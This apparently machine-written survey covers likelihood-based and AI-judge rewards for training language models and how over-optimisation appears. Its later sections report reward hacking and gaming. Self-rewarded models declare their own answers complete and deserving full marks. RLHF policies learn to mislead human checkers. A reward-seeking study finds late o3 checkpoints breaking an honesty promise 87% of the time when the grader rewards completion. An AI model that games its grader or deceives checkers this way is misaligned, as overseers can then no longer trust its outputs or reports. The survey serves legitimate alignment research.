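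*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean token probability because the product of the token probabilities is very sensitive to single tokens. If a synonym lowers the first of three probabilities from 0.05 to 0.01 and the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the product falls by a factor of five, while the mean only falls from 0.55 to 0.54. But the mean also dilutes important tokens. In a 20-token answer with one decisive number, raising that number's probability from 0.05 to 0.95 adds 0.045 to the mean and 2.9 to the answer's log-probability.

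The fifth version scores several chains of thought together. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from the policy's overall chance of giving the reference answer, which is an average over all the reasoning it might write. The logarithm of that average is never lower than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so the log-probability reward underestimates the quantity they want to maximise. Their method, JEPO, uses a closer estimate from a group of G chains:

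log( ( π(a*|x,z₁) + … + π(a*|x,z_G) ) / G )

Each chain's credit is this score minus the same score computed from the other chains alone. If three chains give the answer a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.0001, the fourth gets a credit of −0.29 under JEPO. Under the log-probability reward, its reward is 9.1 below the average of the others. JEPO therefore penalizes an occasional failed attempt much less.

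### Who does the scoring

In all five versions, the scorer is the current policy, so the reward can rise either because the reasoning has improved or because the policy has become better at predicting reference answers regardless of the reasoning. The methods differ in how directly they encourage the second. Zhou and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues include the term that trains on the reference answer, while Yu, Ji and colleagues leave it out and update only on text the policy generated.

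With a frozen scorer that term is zero, so the policy can increase its reward only by writing reasoning that helps the scorer predict the answer. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) uses this design. The policy reads information about a story and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. A separate story generator then scores the human author's chapter with and without the plan. The reward is the percentage by which the plan lowers the chapter's per-token perplexity, so a fall from 20 to 18 gives a reward of 10%. The paper uses either this percentage directly or thresholds that convert it into a few fixed reward levels. The comparison without the plan is useful with thresholds because some chapters are much more predictable than others.

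*NOVER* (2025) uses a copy of the policy as the scorer and moves the copy's weights a tenth of the way towards the current policy's every 100 steps. It ranks the responses to each prompt by the scorer's perplexity on the reference answer and rewards them by rank. Probability and log-probability would therefore give the same rewards, since both put the responses in the same order.

With a frozen scorer, the reasoning grew into long, garbled text in some runs, and in others it shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the subject of the problem. Updating the scorer helped a good deal, although the reasoning still occasionally got out of control. Training became stable after two further changes: an extra reward for responses that were both shorter and lower in perplexity than others, and a rule that badly formatted responses receive zero reward.

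The formula may have contributed to the overlong reasoning. It divides the answer's mean log-probability by 1 plus the logarithm of the reasoning's length before converting it to perplexity. If the mean log-probability is −1, lengthening the reasoning from 20 to 2,000 tokens lowers the adjusted perplexity from 1.28 to 1.12, even though the answer is no more likely. The extra reward for brevity counteracts this, so it may partly be correcting a problem that the adjustment created.

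The final method did well on free-form answers. Averaged over seven datasets that included general reasoning, story writing and translation, Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.3% after training with this method, compared with 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 34.6% when only prompted to reason. A Gemini model graded the open-ended answers. Supervised fine-tuning did better on a dataset where some questions rest on a false premise and the right response is to decline (29.7% against 23.4%). The policy rarely declined on its own, and a method that trains only on the policy's own text can't reinforce responses the policy never produces.

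### Results with short answers

Zhou and colleagues avoided vanishing probabilities by training only on answers of fewer than seven tokens. They used about 61,000 questions from many fields and compared VeriFree with training in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model checks the policy's answer against the reference. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, VeriFree raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 59.8% to 67.2%, and training with the checking model raised it to 65.9%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the checking model. The checking model was therefore unnecessary for reaching these scores. Its reward also included penalties for format and length, so differences this small are weak evidence about which way of scoring is better.

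Yu, Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions with no limit on answer length, and added two refinements. The first subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. If that score is 0.5 and four responses score 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, their rewards are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The second drops prompts whose responses all earn similar rewards, because these are usually too easy or too hard for the model to learn from. The threshold for dropping a prompt follows a moving average, since the typical spread of rewards changes during training. The table shows accuracy on two sets of quantitative problems when they removed one component at a time.

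| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.4% | 37.6% |
| Full method | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| Without subtracting the no-reasoning score | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| Without dropping prompts | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| Likelihood of the whole answer instead of the mean token probability | 33.5% | 34.2% |

The last row is below the untrained model, so training on the likelihood of the whole answer made the model worse once the data included longer answers. Subtracting the no-reasoning score should not change the update by itself, because that score is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels out. *NOVER* omits a similar step for this reason. The gain seen with the subtraction must come either from setting negative values to zero, which stops the policy from learning to prefer one unhelpful chain of thought to another, or from noise between runs.

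Yu, Ji and colleagues also tested the reward without training on it. Annotators marked responses to 50 general questions as correct or incorrect. A set of fixed rules ranked correct responses above incorrect ones 61% of the time (counting ties as half), and a trained checking model did so 69% of the time. The mean token probability did so about 90% of the time, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards. Even a scorer with half a billion parameters beat the checking model. Like other ranking tests, this one covers only responses that nobody had optimised against the score.

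Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, training two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, on four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR have short answers, while Alpaca (general instructions) and NuminaProof (mathematical proofs) mostly have long ones. The binary reward was 100 for an exact match, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. The table shows Llama's results on MATH. Greedy accuracy is measured by always choosing the most likely next token, and sampled accuracy by drawing tokens according to the model's unmodified probabilities. Perplexity is measured on the reference answer, given the policy's reasoning.

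| Reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity | Reasoning length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.29 | 327 |
| Binary | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.87 | 321 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.14 | 314 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 2.95 | 320 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.21 | 299 |
| Per-token log-probability | 43.7% | 34.8% | 2.25 | 303 |
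| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.63 | 5 |

All the rewards gave about the same greedy accuracy, and two runs per setting are too few to rank them reliably. The differences in the next two columns are much larger, and they also appeared with Qwen and on DeepScaleR. On DeepScaleR, for example, Qwen had a sampled accuracy of 25.8% and a perplexity of 1.80 with the log-probability reward, compared with 38.6% and 34.85 with the binary reward.

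A small example shows why accuracy and perplexity conflict. Suppose that after a certain kind of reasoning, the reference answer is A in 70% of problems and B in 30%. The log-probability reward is highest when the policy gives A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Greedy decoding is then right 70% of the time, but sampling is right only 58% of the time. The probability reward is highest when the policy always writes A. Both decoding methods are then right 70% of the time, but B gets almost zero probability, which makes perplexity very high. Log-probability training therefore keeps the policy's uncertainty in its output, which is useful if a developer wants calibrated probabilities but lowers accuracy if the deployed system samples at temperature 1.

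Zhou and colleagues suggested that the constant weight might explain why earlier log-probability methods did worse than binary rewards. Kwiatkowski and colleagues instead suspect that the earlier tests measured sampled accuracy, and they found no general loss from log-probability rewards under greedy decoding. To include JEPO, they also ran tests with smaller groups of four responses. JEPO and the plain log-probability reward did not differ strongly under greedy decoding, but JEPO's sampled accuracy was 3.5 to 6.2 points higher in all four combinations of model and dataset.

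*GeneralThinker* reports a similar comparison on a mixture of mathematics and general questions. The log-probability and binary rewards both averaged 31.5% on maths and science benchmarks, but the log-probability reward did better on general knowledge (36.4% against 34.6%). The paper then adds a score for each token of the reasoning. This score is the token's log-probability under the current policy when the prompt includes the answer, minus its log-probability under the frozen starting model when the prompt does not include it. The score only shifts credit between tokens within a response.

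Adding the token scores without limits made training unstable and lowered the general average to 34.3%. Limiting extreme values, and preventing the token score from reversing the sign of a response's overall credit, raised the maths and science average to 34.0% and the general average to 37.0%. These limits affected fewer than 5% of tokens, so a few extreme scores had caused most of the trouble. More than half of the maths and science gain over the plain log-probability reward comes from one competition test, AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 20% to 30%, a difference of only four problems out of 40.

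### Why the reasoning disappears on long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues had no automatic way to grade the policy's long answers, so they measured only how well the policy predicted the reference answer. These are the results for Llama on proofs.

| Reward | Perplexity | Reasoning length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 | 9 |
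| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
| Per-token log-probability | 3.06 | 9 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |

The policy learned nothing from the probability reward, as expected from the arithmetic. The other rewards worked, but only by almost eliminating the reasoning. With the log-probability reward, Qwen's reasoning on proofs fell from 226 tokens to 5 (both counts include a few formatting tokens), and both models behaved similarly on Alpaca. Without reasoning, the first term of the update has nothing to train and the second is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the matching perplexities are unsurprising. On the short-answer datasets, log-probability rewards also shortened the reasoning at first, but its length recovered later in training.

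Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the initial drop to the untrained model. They sampled 1,000 chains of thought for each of 100 problems and correlated their length with the log-probability of the reference answer. Within each problem, longer chains of thought tended to give the reference answer a lower log-probability, for both proofs and MATH. The correlation was slightly positive when they pooled all the proof problems, but training compares responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within each problem is the relevant one. When they used probability instead of log-probability on MATH, the correlation within problems was slightly positive, and training on that reward caused no drop. They also found that the untrained model predicted the reference answer better directly after the question than after its own reasoning.

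A proof's likelihood may depend mostly on tokens that reasoning doesn't help predict. Suppose reasoning raises the log-probability of ten key tokens in a 300-token proof by 0.5 each, which adds 5 to the total. If it also separates the proof from the question and so lowers the log-probability of each of the other 290 tokens by 0.02, that subtracts 5.8, and the reward is higher without the reasoning. In a three-token answer, by contrast, almost every token depends on the solution.

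They tried three remedies.

- A stronger KL penalty towards the starting model kept the reasoning longer but made the reference answers less likely.
- A penalty for every token below a minimum length, which they varied from 100 to 500 tokens, had the same effect.
- A "warm start" first trained the model to predict reference answers after its own reasoning, without training the reasoning itself. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched supervised fine-tuning.

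The warm start makes it less likely that unfamiliarity with the format is the whole explanation. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest two others. The first is that long reasoning may take longer to train, because the algorithm has to work out which of many tokens helped. They point out that this doesn't explain why probability rewards cause no drop on short answers, and that if it were right, the length penalty should have helped. The second, which they did not test, is that writing a long answer lets the model do the necessary computation internally, so separate reasoning adds little. They also considered that the supervised term might outweigh the reinforcement-learning term. *NOVER*'s reasoning collapsed without a supervised term, so one isn't necessary for a collapse, although it may make a collapse more likely.

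Tang and colleagues got a different result on proofs. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on about 58,000 proofs, and at both sizes JEPO eventually predicted unseen proofs better than supervised fine-tuning did. Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute this to training about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate (4 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁵ in their own runs). Tang and colleagues' models were also larger. JEPO generates four chains of thought per proof, so it uses much more computation than supervised fine-tuning when the two are compared after the same number of passes over the data. However, its advantage remained after supervised fine-tuning had levelled off.

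That result depended on the supervised term, without which JEPO levelled off at a worse likelihood on proofs. On MATH, however, weighting the term heavily encouraged the policy to memorise answers despite poor reasoning. Tang and colleagues suggest that the reasoning for a short problem contains the whole solution, whereas the reasoning for a proof is more like an outline from which the policy must still learn to write the proof. They also found that JEPO worked badly on proofs when they divided the log-probability by length. In the other study, the same division made little difference when the reward was the plain log-probability. With that reward, the division changes only how much each problem counts. JEPO divides before averaging over chains, so the division changes how much credit each chain receives.

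Both studies of proofs measured only likelihood, so neither shows whether the trained models wrote correct proofs more often. *NOVER* graded free-form answers and found that reasoning clearly helped. Its answers were not full proofs, but the contrast suggests that likelihood may understate how much reasoning improves an answer.

### What the policy can still exploit

The policy can't copy the reference answer into its reasoning, because it doesn't see that answer while writing, but it can guess. A chain of thought that asserts the right answer without an argument makes that answer very likely and earns nearly the maximum under all these rewards, as it would with a binary reward. The rewards differ in how they treat wrong guesses. On a question with four options that the policy can't tell apart, reasoning that leaves each option at 0.25 earns an average probability of 0.25. So does a blind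 guess that puts 0.97 on one option and 0.01 on each of the others. The average log-probability is −1.39 for the undecided reasoning and −3.46 for the guess, so only the log-probability reward discourages blind guessing. It may also encourage vague reasoning that never commits to an answer.

*GeneralThinker*'s token scores create a more direct incentive to reveal the answer. The copy of the model that computes them has the answer in its prompt, so it is likely to give higher scores to a sentence that states the answer early, even if no argument supports it. *GeneralThinker* warns that its scores may reflect such cues, or formatting, instead of the steps that led to the answer.

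The opposite error occurs when reasoning leads to a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. If the reference is "8/5", a model that has reasoned in decimals may assign probability 0.9 to "1.6" and only 0.05 to "8/5", so its reasoning gets no more reward than wrong reasoning. This penalty depends on how the model reasoned, so it doesn't cancel out as a penalty applied equally to all responses to a prompt would, and the policy learns to reason towards the reference's wording. *Checking the Checkers* describes this as a trade-off in which VeriFree avoids the false acceptances of a checking model but takes on the false rejections of exact matching. *DARL* (2026) aims to encourage more varied answers within this family of methods.

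Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to the MATH training data, using a program to confirm the equivalence, and accuracy improved only slightly. This suggests that training on a single form of the answer loses little in mathematics, where an answer has few common forms. However, Tang and colleagues note that adding up the probabilities of all acceptable forms would generally take too much computation, even when a program can recognise each one.

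In their own experiments, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on maths problems where a program could check at most 60% of the answers. Rewards from the program raised accuracy on unseen problems but did not make the reference answers more likely, presumably because the model was becoming more likely to write other correct forms. JEPO improved both accuracy and the likelihood of the reference answers, and it did slightly better than the program's rewards when a judge model also accepted answers that the program had missed. The best overall results came from using the program's reward when at least one response to a prompt passed and JEPO when none did.

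## Training on an AI judge's verdict, and what over-optimisation looks like

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer, and for many, nobody could write one that covers every good response. A developer can instead ask a judge model to assess each response, and use the probability it gives to a favourable verdict as the reward. This works for any kind of text, but the policy can learn to influence the verdict without writing better answers.

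### Turning a verdict into a reward

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, introduced training on an AI judge's verdicts in *Constitutional AI*. They kept human labels for helpfulness but replaced the labels for harmlessness with a language model's verdicts. The model read a conversation, a written principle and two responses marked (A) and (B). The researchers converted the log-probabilities of the two options into probabilities that summed to one, and trained a reward model to match those probabilities.

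These "soft" labels worked much better than labels of 0 and 1 as long as the judge answered immediately. When the judge first wrote out its reasoning, the reasoning usually named the winner, so the probability of that option was close to 1 even in doubtful cases. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without the clamp, the policy learned to write more extreme responses.

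The reason is probably the size of the rewards. A reward model trained on such labels learns a difference in score equal to the label's log-odds, which is 4.6 for a label of 0.99 but only 0.41 for a label of 0.60. For a confidently labelled pair, clamping therefore has about the same effect as making the KL penalty eleven times as strong. It also turns 0.70 and 0.99 into the same label, which loses little if the judge's confidence was poorly calibrated. With too much training, the policy still became overly harsh with users who made harmful requests, and it added stock reassurances that the user was valued and cared for.

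Lee and colleagues, whose soft labels came from the tokens "1" and "2", also had to deal with the judge's order bias, so they showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 picked the same position both times in 18% of pairs, nearly always the first, while the smallest did so in 56%, nearly always the second. Picking the same position both times meant favouring a different response each time, so the averaged label for those pairs depended on which of the two verdicts was more confident.

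Their direct method skips the reward model and uses the probability-weighted average of the judge's ratings as the reward. The weighting preserves small differences between responses. If the judge's most likely rating is 8 for every response, using that rating as the reward gives the policy nothing to learn from, but weighted averages of 7.8 and 8.1 still rank the responses.

In a simpler design, the developer asks the judge a yes-or-no question, such as whether the response is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. The developer then has to choose a scale for that probability, which determines which improvements are rewarded most.

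| Probability of "Yes" for two responses | Difference in probability | Difference in log-probability | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.009 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 and 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 2.3 |

With the plain probability as the reward, the policy gains most from changing the verdict of a judge whose probability is near 0.5. Log-odds keep rewarding the policy for raising a probability that is already close to 1, which seems likely to encourage over-optimisation. Algorithms that divide the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation partly undo the effect of choosing the plain probability, because they magnify small differences when all the responses score about the same.

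The verdict can also be a remark that a user might make next. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, wrote ten positive and ten negative remarks for each of three qualities: understanding, engagingness and instruction following. One of the positive remarks is "That makes perfect sense!" A response's score for a quality is the average log-probability of the positive remarks after the response, minus the average for the negative ones. The remarks are the same for every response, so their length and phrasing don't directly favour any response.

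Without extra training, this score matched strong reward models on twelve benchmarks of response quality. Zhang, Chong and colleagues then had a model write several responses to each prompt, and used the highest-scoring one as the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected example for further training. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark graded by GPT-4, by 4.45 points. Picking from a handful of responses optimises the score only mildly. A policy trained on the score for thousands of updates might, for example, learn to end with "Does that make sense?" because this makes the reply "That makes perfect sense!" more likely, even when the explanation is confusing.

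### AI feedback compared with human feedback

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of human and AI preference labels. They trained small PaLM 2 policies on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They trained one reward model on existing human preference labels and another on labels that the largest PaLM 2 model gave to the same kind of data. Human raters then ranked the policies' outputs without knowing their source. The baseline is the supervised model that each policy started from.

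| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to baseline | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Direct AI reward preferred to baseline | 74% | 66% |

On the harmless dialogue task, raters judged 88% of responses harmless from the model trained on AI feedback, compared with 76% from the model trained on human feedback and 64% from the model before either kind of training. Adding AI labels to human ones brought no improvement over human labels alone. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

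Length accounts for a good part of the gains in summarisation. Summaries averaged 164 characters after AI feedback and 161 after human feedback, compared with 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that at equal length the win rates for summaries would fall to 59% and 61%, which removes more than half of each policy's advantage. The win rates for helpful dialogue hardly changed. AI and human feedback remained tied after the correction.

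The reward models' accuracy poorly predicted the quality of the policies trained with them. On summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels agreed with held-out human preferences 74.2% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 79.3%, yet raters liked the resulting policies equally. Another reward model, trained on AI labels from a simpler prompt, reached 77.9% but produced a worse policy than the 74.2% model did.

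This comparison was also not designed to show over-optimisation. For each policy, the researchers picked four high-scoring checkpoints, had a language model compare them with the baseline, read a dozen examples themselves and kept the best checkpoint. This is good practice, but it leaves out any checkpoints that had trained for too long. Summaries from the trained policies still showed one possible sign of reward hacking. They often ended in stray full stops or spaces, which the researchers removed before showing the summaries to raters.

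Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, questioned where the gains from AI feedback come from. Many open models of the time were first trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers and then trained on the verdicts of GPT-4, a stronger model. Models that Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned only on GPT-4's answers did better than models trained in two stages. They concluded that nearly all of the apparent benefit of AI feedback arose because the judge was a stronger model than the one that wrote the training answers. The benefit also varied considerably with the base model, the judge and the method of evaluation.

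That criticism could apply to the main results of Lee and colleagues, because their judge was much larger than their policy and they didn't try fine-tuning on the judge's own summaries. But it can't explain their result for the direct method on helpful dialogue, where the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint. There was no stronger model to copy, yet raters preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. A model can apparently recognise better answers than it usually writes, at least for a while. How much of the gain a developer could get by imitation instead has to be worked out separately for each pair of models.

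### When the judge's score and quality part

To detect over-optimisation, researchers need to track three things during training: the proxy score the policy maximises, a separate "gold" score that stands in for real quality, and the policy's distance from its starting point, usually measured by KL divergence.

A small example produces the typical curve. Suppose the starting policy writes a mediocre answer 70% of the time, a good one 29.9% of the time, and a confident but wrong one 0.1% of the time. The judge scores these answers 0, 1 and 2, but their true values are 0, 1 and −1. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(score/β).

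| KL penalty | Average judge score | Average true value | Share of impressive wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.1% |
| β = 1 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.5% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.8% |
| β = 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.33 | 33% |
| β = 0.1 | 1.99 | −0.97 | 99% |

An audit before training would have found the judge almost perfect, because it misjudges only one response in a thousand. During the first half of the optimisation, its score and the true value rise together. The policy moves to the outputs that the judge was wrong about from the start, while the judge itself gets no worse during training.

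The pattern in the table follows an exact rule. As 1/β increases, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the judge's score over the policy's current outputs. The average judge score never falls, because its rate of change is the score's variance, which cannot be negative. The average true value rises as long as better answers still tend to get higher scores, and peaks when they stop doing so. A developer can detect this turning point, which testing the judge on a fixed benchmark misses, by having people or an independent judge rate a sample of current outputs and checking whether the ratings still correlate with the reward.

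Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate outputs at every stage of many runs would have cost too much, so they trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on human comparisons and used it as a synthetic gold standard in place of human raters. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. Finally, they optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's score.

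With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed simple formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty weight). Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in gold score is 0.90 with 16 samples, peaks at 1.00 with about 150 and falls to 0.81 with 10,000. Most of the gain comes early, and the later decline is gradual enough that a developer who looks only at the proxy score could easily miss it.

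Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to higher peak gold scores. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but didn't over-optimise noticeably more. The KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance but didn't improve the gold score at that distance, so its effect was about the same as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that the penalty's effect might depend on their settings.

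The synthetic gold standard makes such curves affordable, but they probably look better than they would if people scored the responses. The gold model and the proxies are the same kind of network, and the proxies were trained directly on the gold model's labels, so a response that both wrongly score highly counts as good. The same problem arises when one AI judge supplies the reward and another the independent score, since the static audits found that judges share many biases.

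Jane Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had a language model repeatedly revise essays to raise their ratings from a judge that used the same underlying model. The judge's ratings rose, while the essays' quality, as rated by people, stagnated or fell. The model's weights didn't change, so a model can exploit a judge without reinforcement learning, just by reading its feedback. The effect depended on the model's size and on how much of the conversation the writer and the judge shared.

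### Traits that rise without being rewarded

The covariance rule applies to any trait, including one that doesn't affect the judge's verdict. Suppose half of a policy's answers are thorough and half are thin, and 60% of the thorough ones contain bulleted lists, compared with 40% of the thin ones. Training with a judge that rewards only thoroughness will still raise the share of answers with lists from 50% to 60%, if the policy learns to always be thorough and 60% of its thorough answers still contain lists.

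*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation, which in its simplest form equates the change in a trait's average with the trait's covariance with reproductive success. The first experiment trains a toy policy with a finite set of actions, each with a hidden quality that determines its reward. The average of a trait that doesn't affect the reward rises when the trait correlates positively with quality and falls when it correlates negatively, and the equation reproduces the observed curve. The trait can't change if none of the available actions displays it. The paper then tests the equation on small language models.

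This makes training results harder to interpret. If summaries get longer after training on AI feedback, the judge may score longer summaries higher because of their length, or good summaries may have happened to be longer among the policy's early samples. In the second case, lengthening a summary would not by itself raise the reward, and the trend should stop once the policy writes good summaries consistently. To tell the two apart, a researcher can change a trait such as length while keeping the content the same and see whether the reward changes.

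### Stronger, more numerous and fresher judges

The curves of Gao and colleagues suggest that better judges delay the turning point. In the toy example, training with a judge that scored the impressive wrong answer at 1 instead of 2 would never make that answer more common relative to good answers. A judge's ordinary accuracy also improves with size. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model's labels matched human preferences 78.0% of the time, compared with 73.8% for a smaller model and 62.7% for the smallest. But the smallest model was also the judge in the direct method, which achieved a 74% win rate, so a mediocre judge can still train a good policy if the developer stops in time.

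Ensembles of reward models help when their members make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the synthetic-gold experiment with several proxies and rewarded the policy conservatively, for example with the lowest of their scores. This nearly eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. It also reduced over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of separately pretrained reward models worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Some kinds of reward hacking survived in both because all the members made the same error, which taking the lowest score cannot correct.

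Including a reference answer in the judge's prompt gives the judge something to check responses against, which should help most when the answer is short and definite. Researchers have found that even with a reference answer, judges sometimes accept responses with practically no content. A policy that happens to produce such a response during training can converge on it very quickly.

Refreshing the judge addresses a different weakness, which is that a reward model learns from responses written by an early version of the policy. Lee and colleagues call the reward model "stale" once the policy writes other kinds of text. They suggest that staleness is one reason their direct method, which uses the judge's ratings as the reward, did better than a reward model trained on labels from the same small judge. Raters preferred the direct method's summaries 60% of the time. The comparison doesn't isolate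 staleness, because the direct method also replaces comparisons with ratings and avoids whatever is lost in training a second model.

New labels would help in the toy example if a person supplied them. Among 1,000 responses, the impressive wrong answer appears about once under the starting policy and about 330 times at β = 0.2, so a labeller who recognises the error will mark it hundreds of times. An AI labeller with the original blind spot will prefer the wrong answer hundreds of times, and retraining on those labels will reinforce the reward model's mistake. An off-the-shelf judge was never trained on the policy's outputs, so it can't become stale in the technical sense, but it will keep the blind spot.

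The extreme case of a fresh judge is the policy judging itself. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), Qwen3.5-2B answered prompts, mostly about itself, and then rated each answer from 0 to 9 with no criteria. The rating was the reward for the answer. Over 600 updates, 60 runs with different random seeds produced very different models. Some claimed humanlike feelings, others wrote strings of hyphenated words, and others learned to declare that their answer was complete and deserved full marks.

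Zhong calls this a toy project, and it included no gold score. Still, the spread between runs is consistent with a judge that has no fixed standard. The untrained model already rated itself highly, giving a 9 in 42 of the 71 test ratings that contained a single number. Rating differences between answers to the same prompt must often have been small and partly random, and any update that made one style more common also changed the judge.

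Self-evaluation is also one of four weaknesses that *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) deliberately built into training environments. The others were a proxy metric, an opportunity to tamper with the reward, and rules that applied only in certain contexts. Models often learned to exploit these weaknesses without being told to.

### Human judges and the dispute over misleading answers

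Replacing the AI judge with people doesn't remove the problem, since people also approve some wrong answers. It is less clear how serious the problem is in ordinary RLHF. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people a few minutes to check the results. Training didn't make the models better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs. The researchers presented this as a side effect of standard practice, and later work has often cited it as an example of naturally occurring misalignment.

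Other researchers who started to build on the code came to doubt the set-up. For the story questions, the training program had cut the policy's input to fewer than 500 tokens, so in most cases the policy lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models received only the question, the possible answers and the policy's argument, not the story. In these conditions, guessing and arguing persuasively is about the best a policy can do. The retrained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time. In the programming task, the limit cut off the problem description in roughly 30% of cases.

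The reviewers reran one of the story experiments with a newer model that could read the whole text and reason before answering, and gave the reward model the story too. Reward and accuracy now rose together. When they cut the text as before but kept their other changes, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore wasn't the only cause of the original result, which must also have depended on the older model or the way it was prompted. The reviewers reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study.

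Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in training software, and that hiding the story from the judge imitates people who have no time to read a long source. The second point is a fair description of much real supervision, though the paper should have stated it. It doesn't justify hiding the story from the policy, which left the policy no honest way to earn a reward. The experiments still show that a policy learns to be persuasive when neither it nor the judge can check the facts, but they are poor evidence of how large the effect is in a competent RLHF pipeline. Anyone who sets up an AI judge can make the same mistake by leaving the source document out of its prompt.

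### Policies that aim at the grader

In the cases so far, the policy drifts towards whatever scores well. A capable model could also work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. In the toy example, the impressive wrong answer started at one in a thousand because the policy had to find it by chance. A policy that reasons about the judge could produce that answer deliberately, which would raise its starting probability.

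*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect this, because a reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers also couldn't just state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a model may recognise that as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

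Their method changes the model's beliefs by fine-tuning.

1. Generate several thousand documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one behaviour, and an equal number in which another authority (users, or the developer's leadership) prefers the opposite.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
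3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behaviour.

The method includes an opposing authority because a model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader wants. Models made this kind of inference in early trials with only one authority. To validate the full method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known authority (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). The method identified the right authority each time on short programming tasks.

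They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised to be honest and can finish only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

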